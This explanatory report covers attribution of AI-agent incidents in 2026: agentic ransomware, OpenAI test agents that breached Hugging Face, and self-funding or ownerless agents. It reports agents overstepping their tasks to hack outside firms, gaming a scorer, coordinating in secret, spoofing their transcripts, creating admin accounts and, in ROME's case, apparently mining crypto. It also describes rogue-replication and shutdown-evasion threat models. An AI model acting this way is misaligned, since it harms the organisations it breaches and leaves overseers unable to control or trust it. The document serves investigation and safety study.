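The ransom address could also lose its value as evidence. Its ratio of 3 assumes that an ownerless agent needs money, but an abandoned agent running on prepaid or stolen computing does not. If that ratio also fell to 1, the odds would be 75 to 1. An abandoned agent might be more likely to copy an example address, since nobody would be there to supply a real one. With an assumed ratio of 0.5, the odds would be 37.5 to 1, lower than before anyone looked at the clues.

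### Did anyone steer the agent?

The same clues provide little evidence about whether a person steered each step. A person would need servers and might supply a password whether they directed the agent closely or launched it and left, so the assumed likelihood ratio of a directed to a launched operation is 1 for both clues. A person watching closely might have noticed the useless bitcoin address, so an assumed ratio of 0.8 seems reasonable for that clue. Starting from even odds, these ratios give a 44% chance that the operation was directed.

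The timing of the commands is more relevant. A person could not easily have diagnosed the failed login and written the correction in 31 seconds. In the second campaign, the agent produced a series of revised scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds. These speeds suggest that nobody was writing the code by hand, but someone could have been watching or choosing the next task whenever the agent finished one.

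In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu used timing to look for that kind of involvement in a ransomware attack on British schools in September 2026, which the security company Bitdefender had investigated. After a failure, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, however much of the command had changed. New tasks took minutes to begin. Baciu suggests that a person was choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries.

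He also acknowledges that, without access to the attacker's machine, Bitdefender could not tell whether somebody was copying text between the model and the victim's computer. A similar comparison for JADEPUFFER would need the time of every command, including the gaps between tasks. Sysdig has published the times of two quick sequences of corrections, where a person is least likely to appear.

### An amateur with a capable model

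Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, had no doubt that a person was in charge. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes him as saying that Sysdig had named the operator JADEPUFFER, but people were applying the name to the agent. He thought the operator looked like an amateur who had let the model encrypt a system without saving the keys and had not supplied a bitcoin address. He worried that if people forgot the operator, they would blame AI for what criminals do with it.

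Walton's explanation fits the first campaign well. It accounts for both the competent break-in and the failure to arrange payment without assuming a secret rehearsal. But the mistakes show only that nobody corrected the agent's work before it attacked. They cannot show that a person was directing it at the time, as Walton says.

ENCFORGE is less consistent with an amateur operator, unless the operator bought it or had a model write it. Key handling improved after Sysdig publicly explained what was wrong with the first version, so the operator could have read that report and fixed the problem. The rehearsal theory would also predict a version that could collect money, so the improvement does not settle which explanation is right.

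Sysdig still says that a person was involved. On 26 August, Clark and his colleague Crystal Morin discussed on Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) how they had identified the agent and determined that a threat actor was directing it. CyberScoop had earlier reported that JADEPUFFER did not overlap with any established ransomware group or nation state. Police have not announced an arrest, and nobody has publicly named the operator.

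## Cases where the trail ends at a company and nobody ordered the act

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming an attacker. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until 20 July.

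### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on a log of more than 17,000 events. The company concluded that an "autonomous agent framework" had carried out the intrusion using many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It thought the framework was probably based on a security research tool. It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Neither possibility included a model run internally by its own developer.

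The guess about a security tool was close, but it did little to identify the attacker. Criminals use such tools too, so the same evidence would also have fit an operation someone had launched deliberately.

Following the accounts would have led to several victims. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. They ran part of the attack from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online. They stored data in someone's account at a service called Organization 1 in the report, using a password or key that had leaked onto the internet.

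Even the command-and-control channel would have led an investigator back to the victim, because Hugging Face hosted it. The agents' script on Hugging Face's machines checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there.

A later timeline from Hugging Face covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company said it reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, as quoted by the link blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. These logs gave Hugging Face an unusually detailed record of what the agents did, but the company still relied on inference to explain why. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company qualified its explanation with "as far as we were able to infer".

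Some evidence pointed to OpenAI. The name of one of its internal servers appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, and Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI machine. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its name could have been in the records for an innocent reason. An employee, an intruder on OpenAI's network or an agent could have sent traffic from the same machine.

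### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date of this contact as 16 July.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about Artifactory, the internal server from which its agents could download software packages. Staff connected the alert to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit a given flaw in a program. At that point they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

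They then found the Organization 1 account and, among the files there, Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and the companies found two more matches:

| Record that both companies had | Why it mattered | How else it could have matched |
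|---|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | Both companies had found the same stolen secrets | Two attackers could have found the same leaked credentials |
| The Organization 1 account | The agents had stored stolen data there | Its login details had leaked, so somebody else could have used it |
| The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server | It connected the intrusion to a machine inside OpenAI | An intruder or an employee could have used the server |

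OpenAI says the matching credentials made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and that the other records supported the connection. Together, the three matches are hard to explain as coincidence. They show which company's machine took part, but not what anyone there had asked for.

The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. OpenAI identified itself as the source about nine days later, a week after the intrusion ended. Agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated work. OpenAI disclosed those uses in August, but its report does not give the date it discovered them.

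In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did find suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems, but it needed Hugging Face's answer to connect that activity with the intrusion. The companies linked the two by comparing their findings, without a technical method like the one Chocron and colleagues propose for linking a victim's evidence to a provider's logs. If Hugging Face had not shared its findings, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

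### What the agents had been asked to do

Once OpenAI knew the agents were its own, it could look up their instructions. It also invited three outside researchers to examine the logs, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that all or nearly all of the agents involved had started with an ExploitGym task. The instructions told each agent to attack its test program only through one particular flaw, and warned that it would fail if it used another approach.

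OpenAI had therefore asked for hacking, but not for an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI owned the machines and started the agents, but the agents chose the target, which makes the intrusion an unintended operation.

The logs nevertheless contained many orders that agents gave one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on Artifactory. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and another became an important coordinator of the attack.

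Wijk and colleagues traced the search for Hugging Face credentials to an agent that noticed a restricted dataset on the site on 9 July and asked the other agents whether any of them had a login. Another agent posted working credentials the next day. An investigator who had only one agent's session might find an instruction to look for the credentials and assume that a person had written it.

The tasks discussed on the message board are further evidence that the agents were not following a person's plan. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed. An order to attack Hugging Face would not obviously explain this concentration. It makes more sense if agents that could not solve their tasks looked for a way to cheat.

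OpenAI and Hugging Face both initially said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The outside researchers found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

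Hugging Face could not have learned from the stolen files alone that nobody ordered the theft. The agents downloaded four of its private code repositories, which could easily look like one AI company spying on another.

OpenAI's decisions could have influenced what the agents did even though nobody ordered it. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, had sometimes rewarded cheating. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. An investigator who reads only the prompt for the July test would miss this history, so the training records are also evidence of how the attack came about.

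### Other incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba

OpenAI also owned the agent that broke into an Australian government website in the Medicare case of June 2026, which Live Science described. The people running the website could have mistaken the break-in for an attempt to steal health records. They would have needed to see the agent's task to learn that it was looking for spending figures.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April. The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest tests, although Anthropic may have identified the breaches sooner.

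One model also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. PyPI's records could lead investigators to the account that uploaded it, but investigators would still need the test instructions to tell an accident from a deliberate attack on people who download software.

*Let It Flow*, a paper that a team at the Chinese company Alibaba published at the end of 2025, describes the training of an agent called ROME. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about attempts to reach parts of the internal network from the training servers, and about traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a break-in or incorrect network settings, but ROME had caused the activity.

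That was a sensible first guess, because criminals often use hijacked cloud servers for mining. But the alerts returned during several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The researchers compared the alert times with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic occurred when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent's tasks had not included any of this.

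An outsider tracing the traffic would have found Alibaba's servers, and the electricity and computing costs would also have led to the company. Only the training records connected the traffic to ROME, and only the task instructions showed that the researchers had not requested it. The paper doesn't give dates for the first alert or the discovery of its cause, so the time between them is unknown.

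The evidence for mining is fairly thin. The paper first describes traffic consistent with mining, and later states as fact that the agent used the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. It does not publish the commands, the amount mined or the address that would have received the proceeds.

The matching times are good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, but weaker evidence that it set out to mine. The agent could have installed a software package with a mining program hidden inside, and the package's developer might have received the money. According to the paper, the agent also opened a connection to an outside machine that allowed access back into Alibaba's network. Identifying that machine or the address for the mining proceeds could help settle whether the agent intended to mine.

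### How far to trust a company's account of its own logs

When Anthropic investigated the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, it was examining a customer's use of its service. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held the most important evidence about its own conduct. It had reason to present the incident as an accident, whether or not it was one.

OpenAI's admission that the agents were its own is fairly credible, because it exposed the company to blame and Hugging Face had records that supported it. A bare statement that nobody had ordered the attack would deserve less weight. If, for example, 95% of companies would say this after an accident and 90% would say it after an attack they had ordered, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the statement would hardly change the odds.

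The agents' transcripts are much better evidence, if they are complete and genuine. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models for their analysis. At first they had about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tested this set and found that it contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the test and put the share at roughly 30%.

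OpenAI then supplied a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To check how complete it was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action behind 93 and probable or clear authors for another six. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

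This was one of the most useful parts of the review, because outsiders showed that the first selection was far from complete and got the company to provide more. Comparing the transcripts with the message board could show whether they agreed, but the messages also came from OpenAI, so the comparison could not reveal anything OpenAI had left out of both.

The agents could also have changed the evidence. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The researchers found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the researchers found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

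OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. However, the outside researchers found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both findings could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. Neither report explains the discrepancy, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

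The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, because there were too many for people to read in the time available. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI decided which dates the review would cover and could remove non-public information from the published version. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their review therefore did not check how OpenAI traced the attack to itself on 20 July, or what its agents did with other people's credentials in May.

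A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR has also called for broader investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says these would examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour, and could take weeks or months.

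Comparing Hugging Face's 17,600 recorded actions with OpenAI's transcripts would help show whether anyone ordered the attack. Hugging Face collected its records before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so OpenAI could not have selected them. If nearly every action had a matching transcript, and every agent in those transcripts had started with an ordinary test task, a secret order would be unlikely. Wijk and colleagues instead traced messages between agents, and relied partly on the two companies for the technical details of the intrusion.

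### Which person inside the company

Even if outsiders trust the logs, they may not be able to tell which person was responsible. Companies often give software a service account, a login that belongs to a program or a team rather than one employee.

In an invented example, four researchers run their tests through an account called "eval-runner". A server log shows that "eval-runner" copied a file at 14:02, when all four had tests running. Investigators have to check the record of each test to find which one copied the file at that time, then see who started that test. If nobody kept those records, all four researchers remain suspects, along with anyone else who knew the password.

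Many research jobs at OpenAI also used one shared credential to reach Artifactory until early July, so the account name did not identify the job or the researcher behind it. After OpenAI removed that credential from new jobs, the agents found a way to exchange messages that, according to Willison, required no login.

The agents also created their own accounts, including one called "karchive7dee-admin", which looks like it might be an administrator's. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. An investigator would not have found the owners of these accounts on the staff list.

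By the end of 13 July, agents had published cryptographic keys under 19 of the names used on the message board, and many messages under those names carried matching signatures. A valid signature shows that the sender had a particular key, so it can connect several messages to one agent more reliably than a name that anyone can type. It does not identify the researcher who started that agent, so investigators still need the company's record of the test.

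That record might contain several people's names. One person may have launched the test, another may have approved it, and a third may have chosen to run the models with fewer safeguards. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI approved the restart of its experiments on 7 July and that its researchers then launched large ExploitGym tests, but do not name anyone. The people who made those decisions could be responsible for carelessness even though none of them asked an agent to attack Hugging Face.

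## AI agents that pay their own costs

OpenAI paid to run the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and victims of key theft pay to run agents they don't know about. An agent with an income could pay its own running costs. Several projects have tried to build such an agent, but there is little public evidence that any has succeeded.

### Having money and covering costs

Qu and colleagues give what they call a self-sovereign agent four properties:

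- operational independence: it works without a person overseeing it in real time
- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed sponsor
- persistence: it can move or copy itself between machines, so no single company can easily shut it down
- adaptive capability: it changes its methods when conditions change.

A self-funding agent earns enough to cover its own running costs. It needs resource autonomy, but it may be unable to copy itself or adapt. Qu and colleagues point out that the company hosting such an agent can still switch it off, however much money it has.

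An AI agent is self-funding only when its earnings cover the model, the server and all its other costs. Having a wallet is a much smaller step. Suppose a developer gives an agent the key to a wallet containing $100. If the agent rents a server for $10, it is spending the developer's money. If a stranger then pays it $5 for an essay, it has earned some money, but not enough to cover the server.

The time an agent has left before its money runs out is its runway:

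days left = balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

An agent that has $500, costs $40 a day to run and earns $15 a day loses $25 a day, so its money runs out in 20 days. If it earned $35 a day, the money would last 100 days. If it earned $40 a day, its balance would stop falling and it would be self-funding.

An agent can break even on average and still run out of money. If this one earned $1,200 at the end of every 30 days, its income would average $40 a day, but its $500 would run out on day 13, so it needs reserves as well as income. An agent running on stolen model access and a hijacked server can continue without either until somebody cuts off its access.

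A self-funding agent can also make money for a person. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which each copy of an agent has a private wallet. Once the balance passes a set amount, the copy sends part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before agents that keep everything they earn.

### Demonstrations with real money

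OpenClaw is open-source software for running agents. In one demonstration, an OpenClaw agent bought a server and model credits for a second agent. This shows that an agent can spend money on another agent, but not that the first agent earned the money. If the owner filled the first agent's wallet, the owner also paid for the second agent indirectly. The second agent could still be harder to switch off if only the first agent had the server's password.

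To judge a demonstration like this, it helps to know who supplied the seed funding, who wrote the goal, where the income came from and whether a person could switch the agent off. Three other agents have left more detailed public accounts:

| Agent | Seed funding | Goal | Income | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding Agent | Source not published | Its developers at Secret Network | Gifts from users; total not published | Whoever runs the host machine |
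| Fortune Cat, on Conway Cloud | Source not published | Probably its creator, within Conway's fixed rules | Hoped for tips and sales; no amount published | Conway, which runs the servers |
| sami, in the OpenLife project | $600 from researchers | The researchers | $50 from a bot and $5 from a book | The researchers |

Conway Cloud belongs to Conway Research, whose founder, Sigil Wen, released software called Automaton in early 2026. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Automaton gives an agent a crypto wallet so that the agent can rent computing power, buy domain names and pay for its own model calls. The agent can also edit its own code. Wen wants it to earn enough to cover its costs, and according to the project's description, an agent that cannot pay "stops existing."

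People still have important roles in this design. The person who sets up an automaton writes its first instruction, which the project calls a genesis prompt, and enters a creator's wallet address. In an update to the same description, Sigil reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud. An agent that pays Conway for computing therefore depends on a company that can cut it off, as an ordinary customer does.

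*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, is a first-person account from Fortune Cat, an agent on this service. The agent had run for more than 230 hours, or nearly ten days, and had about $7.61 in credits left. It had started 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped. The post lists "revenue models that actually work", including articles and paid services, but doesn't state the agent's income or daily costs. Without those figures, readers can't calculate how long its credits would last or tell whether it had spent more than its starting money. The post ends with a tip address whose receipts anyone can look up, but any payments there could have come from the agent's creator.

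Some agents have received much more money. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a crypto wallet, as a partly self-sovereign agent. They note that most such agents depend on one source of money, usually a meme coin, a cryptocurrency people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble. That income could disappear if buyers lose interest or a platform changes its rules.

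### Who can reach a key in sealed hardware

The Funding Agent comes from the team behind Secret Network, a blockchain designed for private computing. Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* explains that people who chat with the agent can send it USDC. When its computing credits run low, the agent moves money from its wallet to its hosting balance. The transfer needs no human approval, and no person is supposed to have the wallet's key.

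The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor seals off from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so any other program that reads it gets only scrambled data. The agent creates its wallet key and signs payments inside this sealed area. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the code it is running, so outsiders can check that the operator has not replaced the published program.

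This locks out the hosting company's staff, even an administrator with full control of the machine. It can also lock out the agent's developer, if the code has no command for exporting the key and accepts no updates that could add one. Anyone who copied the disk would get encrypted data.

Sealed hardware keeps the host from reading the key, but the host can still stop the agent by cutting the power or the network connection. If the key exists nowhere else, switching off the machine permanently would leave the money out of everyone's reach. The seal can also fail. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from sealed environments on Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a hosting company has.

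Autonomys supplies the storage for the agent's memory, so its post is partly an advertisement. The post doesn't give the agent's running costs or how much users have given it. The design shows how an agent could pay its hosting bill without a person holding the key, but not whether enough visitors would keep sending it money.

### Six agents with $600

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer trial, in which six agents ran on OpenClaw, with different language models, for about twelve weeks to mid-June 2026. Each agent started with a balance of $600 and no assigned task. The first agent, sami, started on 27 March with the instruction "Live freely", according to *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026).

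In late April, the researchers gave the agents a reason to try to survive. They removed OpenClaw's standard instructions not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and described the agents as artificial life. They also created accounts for the agents, repaired faults and made changes the agents requested. The agents' running costs do not include this help, although an independent agent would have to do the work itself or pay for it.

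In its first week, sami estimated that it cost $20 a day to run and could last 30 days without income. Just keeping an agent ready to work could be expensive. At first, the software woke sami every five minutes, and dozens of wake-ups a night used most of its daily budget.

None of the six agents earned enough to continue before its money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, a stranger paid $5 for sami's book of essays. Sami would have had to sell three copies a day to cover the allowance, before any fees.

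The agent's own figures are hard to reconcile. *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, a post on its blog, samiopenlife, reports spending of about $2,370 over 75 days and income of $50, from a bot the agent had built. That income covered about 2% of its costs, which averaged about $31.60 a day. But a post from 17 days earlier, *What $15 a Day Buys You*, put the total cost at $870. Another 17 days at $15 a day would bring that to only $1,125.

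The $870 seems to come from multiplying the $15 allowance by all 58 days, including the weeks before the allowance began. That explains why the earlier figure is unreliable but does not confirm the later one. Masumori and colleagues call the $5 sale the first income an agent earned outside a task they assigned, which suggests they don't count the $50.

Misleading versions of the story have spread. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* claimed that the researchers had walked away and that sami had survived by finding work, though it warned readers that its only source was a thread on X. The researchers' paper describes regular human help and an allowance for all the agents. The paper covers events only up to mid-June. In that period sami did not support itself, though it could have earned more by August.

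None of these projects appears to have published audited accounts showing an agent's income, its full costs and how long the income covered them. Without such accounts, a claim that an agent has run for months is weak evidence that it paid its own costs.

### Tests of buying, copying and earning

Researchers have also tested some of the abilities such an agent would need. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Its 20 groups of tasks cover how a model might obtain its own files, get money or computing power, install copies elsewhere and keep them running. For safety, the tests used simulated services where possible.

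The models did well at using cloud companies' websites, renting suitable machines and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they never passed an identity check that required a fake identity document and a matching selfie, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is a generous measure. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time on each attempt has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent:

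1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

In a test, nine failures cost little. A real company might close the account after two or three.

Later models did better on AISI's self-replication tests, with success rising from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that the models also improved at passing identity checks in controlled tests. AISI's results run to the third quarter of 2025 and show these improvements only in simplified settings. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting new computing power and keeping access to it. Models released in 2026 may do better, so these results are more useful as evidence of a trend than as a limit on what agents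 can do now.

An agent that passes a simulated identity check still needs an income to pay its own costs. Vending-Bench, from the safety-testing company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model in version 2 orders stock, sets prices and deals with unreliable suppliers for a simulated year, and is scored on its average final balance over five runs.

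Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. The two scores are not directly comparable because the second came from a test in which three models competed with each other.

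A final balance of $11,182, including the starting money, is about $31 for each day of the year. That is about twice the OpenLife allowance, but the customers and the money were simulated, and the test supplied the business. A self-funding agent would first have to find a business and persuade real companies to deal with it. Masumori and colleagues similarly noticed that their agents were much better at solving problems people gave them than at finding problems whose solution would help keep the agents running.

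Futurism describes a real trial in which an AI-run kiosk in a newspaper's offices began with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. The trial shows how simulated and real results can differ, but it used earlier models than the August test, so it doesn't show how a 2026 model would perform.

### Will self-funding agents become common?

More of these agents can be expected, partly because models are getting cheaper to run. Qu and colleagues (April 2026) cite a cost of about $1 an hour for an agent using MiniMax M2.5, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. At that rate, the blogging agent that reportedly earned $200 in a week would have had about $32 left for other expenses. Its actual costs were probably different, but a modest income could be enough to cover an agent's expenses.

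Even a small surplus could matter if an agent can copy itself. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* argues that agents able to earn more than they spend could survive, multiply and spread into new kinds of work. For example, an agent with $10 left over each day could afford a copy after 30 days if each copy costs $300 to start. If every copy did equally well, the number of agents would double every 30 days and pass 4,000 in about a year. The essay describes its scenarios as illustrative parables, and this calculation is also only illustrative, because it assumes that the 4,000th agent finds as much paid work as the first.

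Competition makes it unlikely that an AI agent could earn enough to pay its own costs. If a model can do a $50 job for $10, thousands of people can rent the same model and offer to do the job for less, and the price might fall to $12. An agent with no legal identity would probably have higher costs than those people, since it might need to replace banned accounts or pay more for a host that doesn't check who its customers are. If this adds $5 to the cost of each job, the agent loses $3 per job at a price that still earns its competitors $2.

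The OpenLife agents ran into some of these obstacles. After four days, sami had earned nothing and described the market for bounties (payments for fixing software) as crowded with other agents. By day 75, according to its blog, three websites had banned, suspended or frozen its accounts, and one job market had rejected all its bids.

Qu and colleagues assess the evidence differently in two versions of their paper. In the version dated 16 March 2026, they say benchmark results show that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks. In the version dated 13 April, they instead emphasise low success rates, citing the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which one leading agent completed only 2.5%. That figure dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The two assessments are compatible, because an agent may profit on the jobs it completes and still lose money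 overall if it spends too much on the jobs it fails.

An agent could earn money through crime without having to compete for freelance work. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) considered whether capable agents could spread outside human control and found no decisive barrier. The agents could raise money through scams, such as impersonating a supplier and asking a company to send its payment to a new account. They could then spread their computing across many small, hidden sites, which the authorities would struggle to find in full.

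METR's argument is most convincing when it says that identity checks alone would not stop such agents. A human accomplice or stolen documents could get an agent past a check, and criminals already have bots that pass some checks automatically. But METR was asking what could stop agents that already had the necessary skills. The OpenLife agents lacked some of those skills, at least for earning money honestly, and scams might not be easy for them either, since criminals also compete with each other.

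Cloud companies and governments can also make it harder for these agents to keep running. Qu and colleagues argue that such controls would make self-sovereign agents less common but could not rule them out, because an agent can spread across several companies and countries. They compare its survival to a race between copying and shutdowns. If companies shut down three copies a day and the agent starts two, a group of 20 copies lasts 20 days, but if it starts four, the group grows. However, more copies mean more purchases and more chances for a hosting company to notice a pattern.

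Qu and colleagues argue that some developers will release an agent they cannot control, either because an agent that can survive losing an account makes money more reliably or because they want to see what happens. The profit motive applies only while the agent pays its developer. A developer who wants that income also has a reason to keep some control, so the first agents to cover their costs may well have people behind them who could stop them but prefer not to.

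## What investigators would find behind a self-funding agent

Suppose police find an agent that sends fake invoices to companies and has paid for its own server and model access for a year. A criminal may be running it, or it may have no owner. The records can look alike, since in either case the agent rents machines, opens accounts and receives money.

### How an agent could end up without an owner

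*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes three ways an agent could become untraceable. Its owner might lose track of it, like a pet without a tag. Another agent might create it and leave nothing in it to identify its origin. Or a developer might deliberately make it untraceable, for example by having it pay its bills from an anonymous cryptocurrency address. In this last case, the developer may still control the agent and take the profits.

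An owner can also die or lose the keys. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) call the agents left behind "feral". Their paper is speculative design built around an invented technical standard dated 2035, so it is not evidence that such agents exist. But they also point out that nothing on a blockchain marks the moment when an agent loses its owner, and that already matters for investigators. Payments from the wallet continue, and the key does not show whether its owner is alive.

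Some agents might never have had a willing owner. Fagan cites the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that nobody would own an agent that another agent had created without instructions. An agent in training might also obtain money or computing power that nobody meant it to have, as Alibaba's ROME agent may have begun to do. The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) overstates what happened, since the article describes attempted mining during training, which falls far short of an agent paying its own costs.

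### The records to expect

The entries in this table are predictions, because nobody appears to have published the records of a confirmed ownerless agent.

| Record | Human-run criminal operation | Agent abandoned by its owner | Agent that never had a willing owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed funding | The criminal's money, perhaps through a mixer | A deposit from the former owner, often from an exchange | Stolen money or credit, or a transfer from another agent |
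| Income | Ransoms, scams or sales of stolen data | The work the owner chose, which may change over time | Whatever work or theft has succeeded so far |
| Spending | Servers and models, plus accomplices and personal expenses | Servers and models, often through the owner's old accounts | Servers and models, unless the agent steals both |
| Cash-out | Likely in the end, through an exchange, gift cards or drops | None after the owner leaves, except by hired workers | None, except by hired workers |
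| Account creation | False names or other people's documents | Early accounts in the owner's name; software opens later ones | Software opens every account or takes over existing ones |
| Hosting | A rented or hijacked server that somebody manages | The owner's account, with no personal logins after a certain date | A hijacked machine, or a host that takes cryptocurrency and asks few questions |
| Contact addresses | A mailbox that a person probably reads | The owner's address, where nobody answers | Mailboxes where only software answers |

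An abandoned agent should be the easiest to recognise. Its oldest accounts may be in a real name, and the owner's logins, instructions and withdrawals should all stop at about the same time. A death certificate for the owner from that month would support the conclusion that the agent was abandoned.

Payment records could still mislead investigators. If the owner had set the agent to send part of its surplus to a personal wallet, the transfers would continue after the owner died, and the owner would appear to be profiting. Investigators would need to check whether anyone had spent the transferred money.

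### When the income goes back into the bills

Investigators usually look for whoever profits from a crime, but an ownerless agent may earn money for nobody except the companies that supply it. If the agent in this example takes $60 a day from fake invoices, it might spend $25 on servers, $30 on model calls and $5 on fees. Investigators tracing the money would reach a hosting company, a model provider and a payment company, all of which had sold an ordinary service at an ordinary price.

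Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement that would produce this pattern by design. Each copy of an agent has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, so the developer receives no income and has no control over the copies. Any surplus stays in the wallets or pays for more copies.

Without a cash-out, police lose what is often their best chance of getting a name. The suppliers' records become more important, partly because the criminal may own one of the suppliers. For example, the agent could pay the criminal's small hosting reseller $25 a day for a server worth $5. On the blockchain, the extra $20 would look like part of a hosting bill. Investigators therefore need to find out who owns each supplier and what it charges other customers.

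### Why a year without cash-out proves little

A patient criminal may also put all the income back into the operation or wait, as the people behind the Bitfinex theft did for years.

Suppose that an ownerless agent has a 0.9 probability of going a year without a cash-out. The figure is below 1 because a hired worker who sells their wages for ordinary money could look like the agent's owner. Suppose the probability is 0.3 for a human-run agent, since some criminals wait and others cash out in ways that investigators miss. If the prior odds of "ownerless" are 1 to 1,000, the calculation is:

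likelihood ratio = 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3

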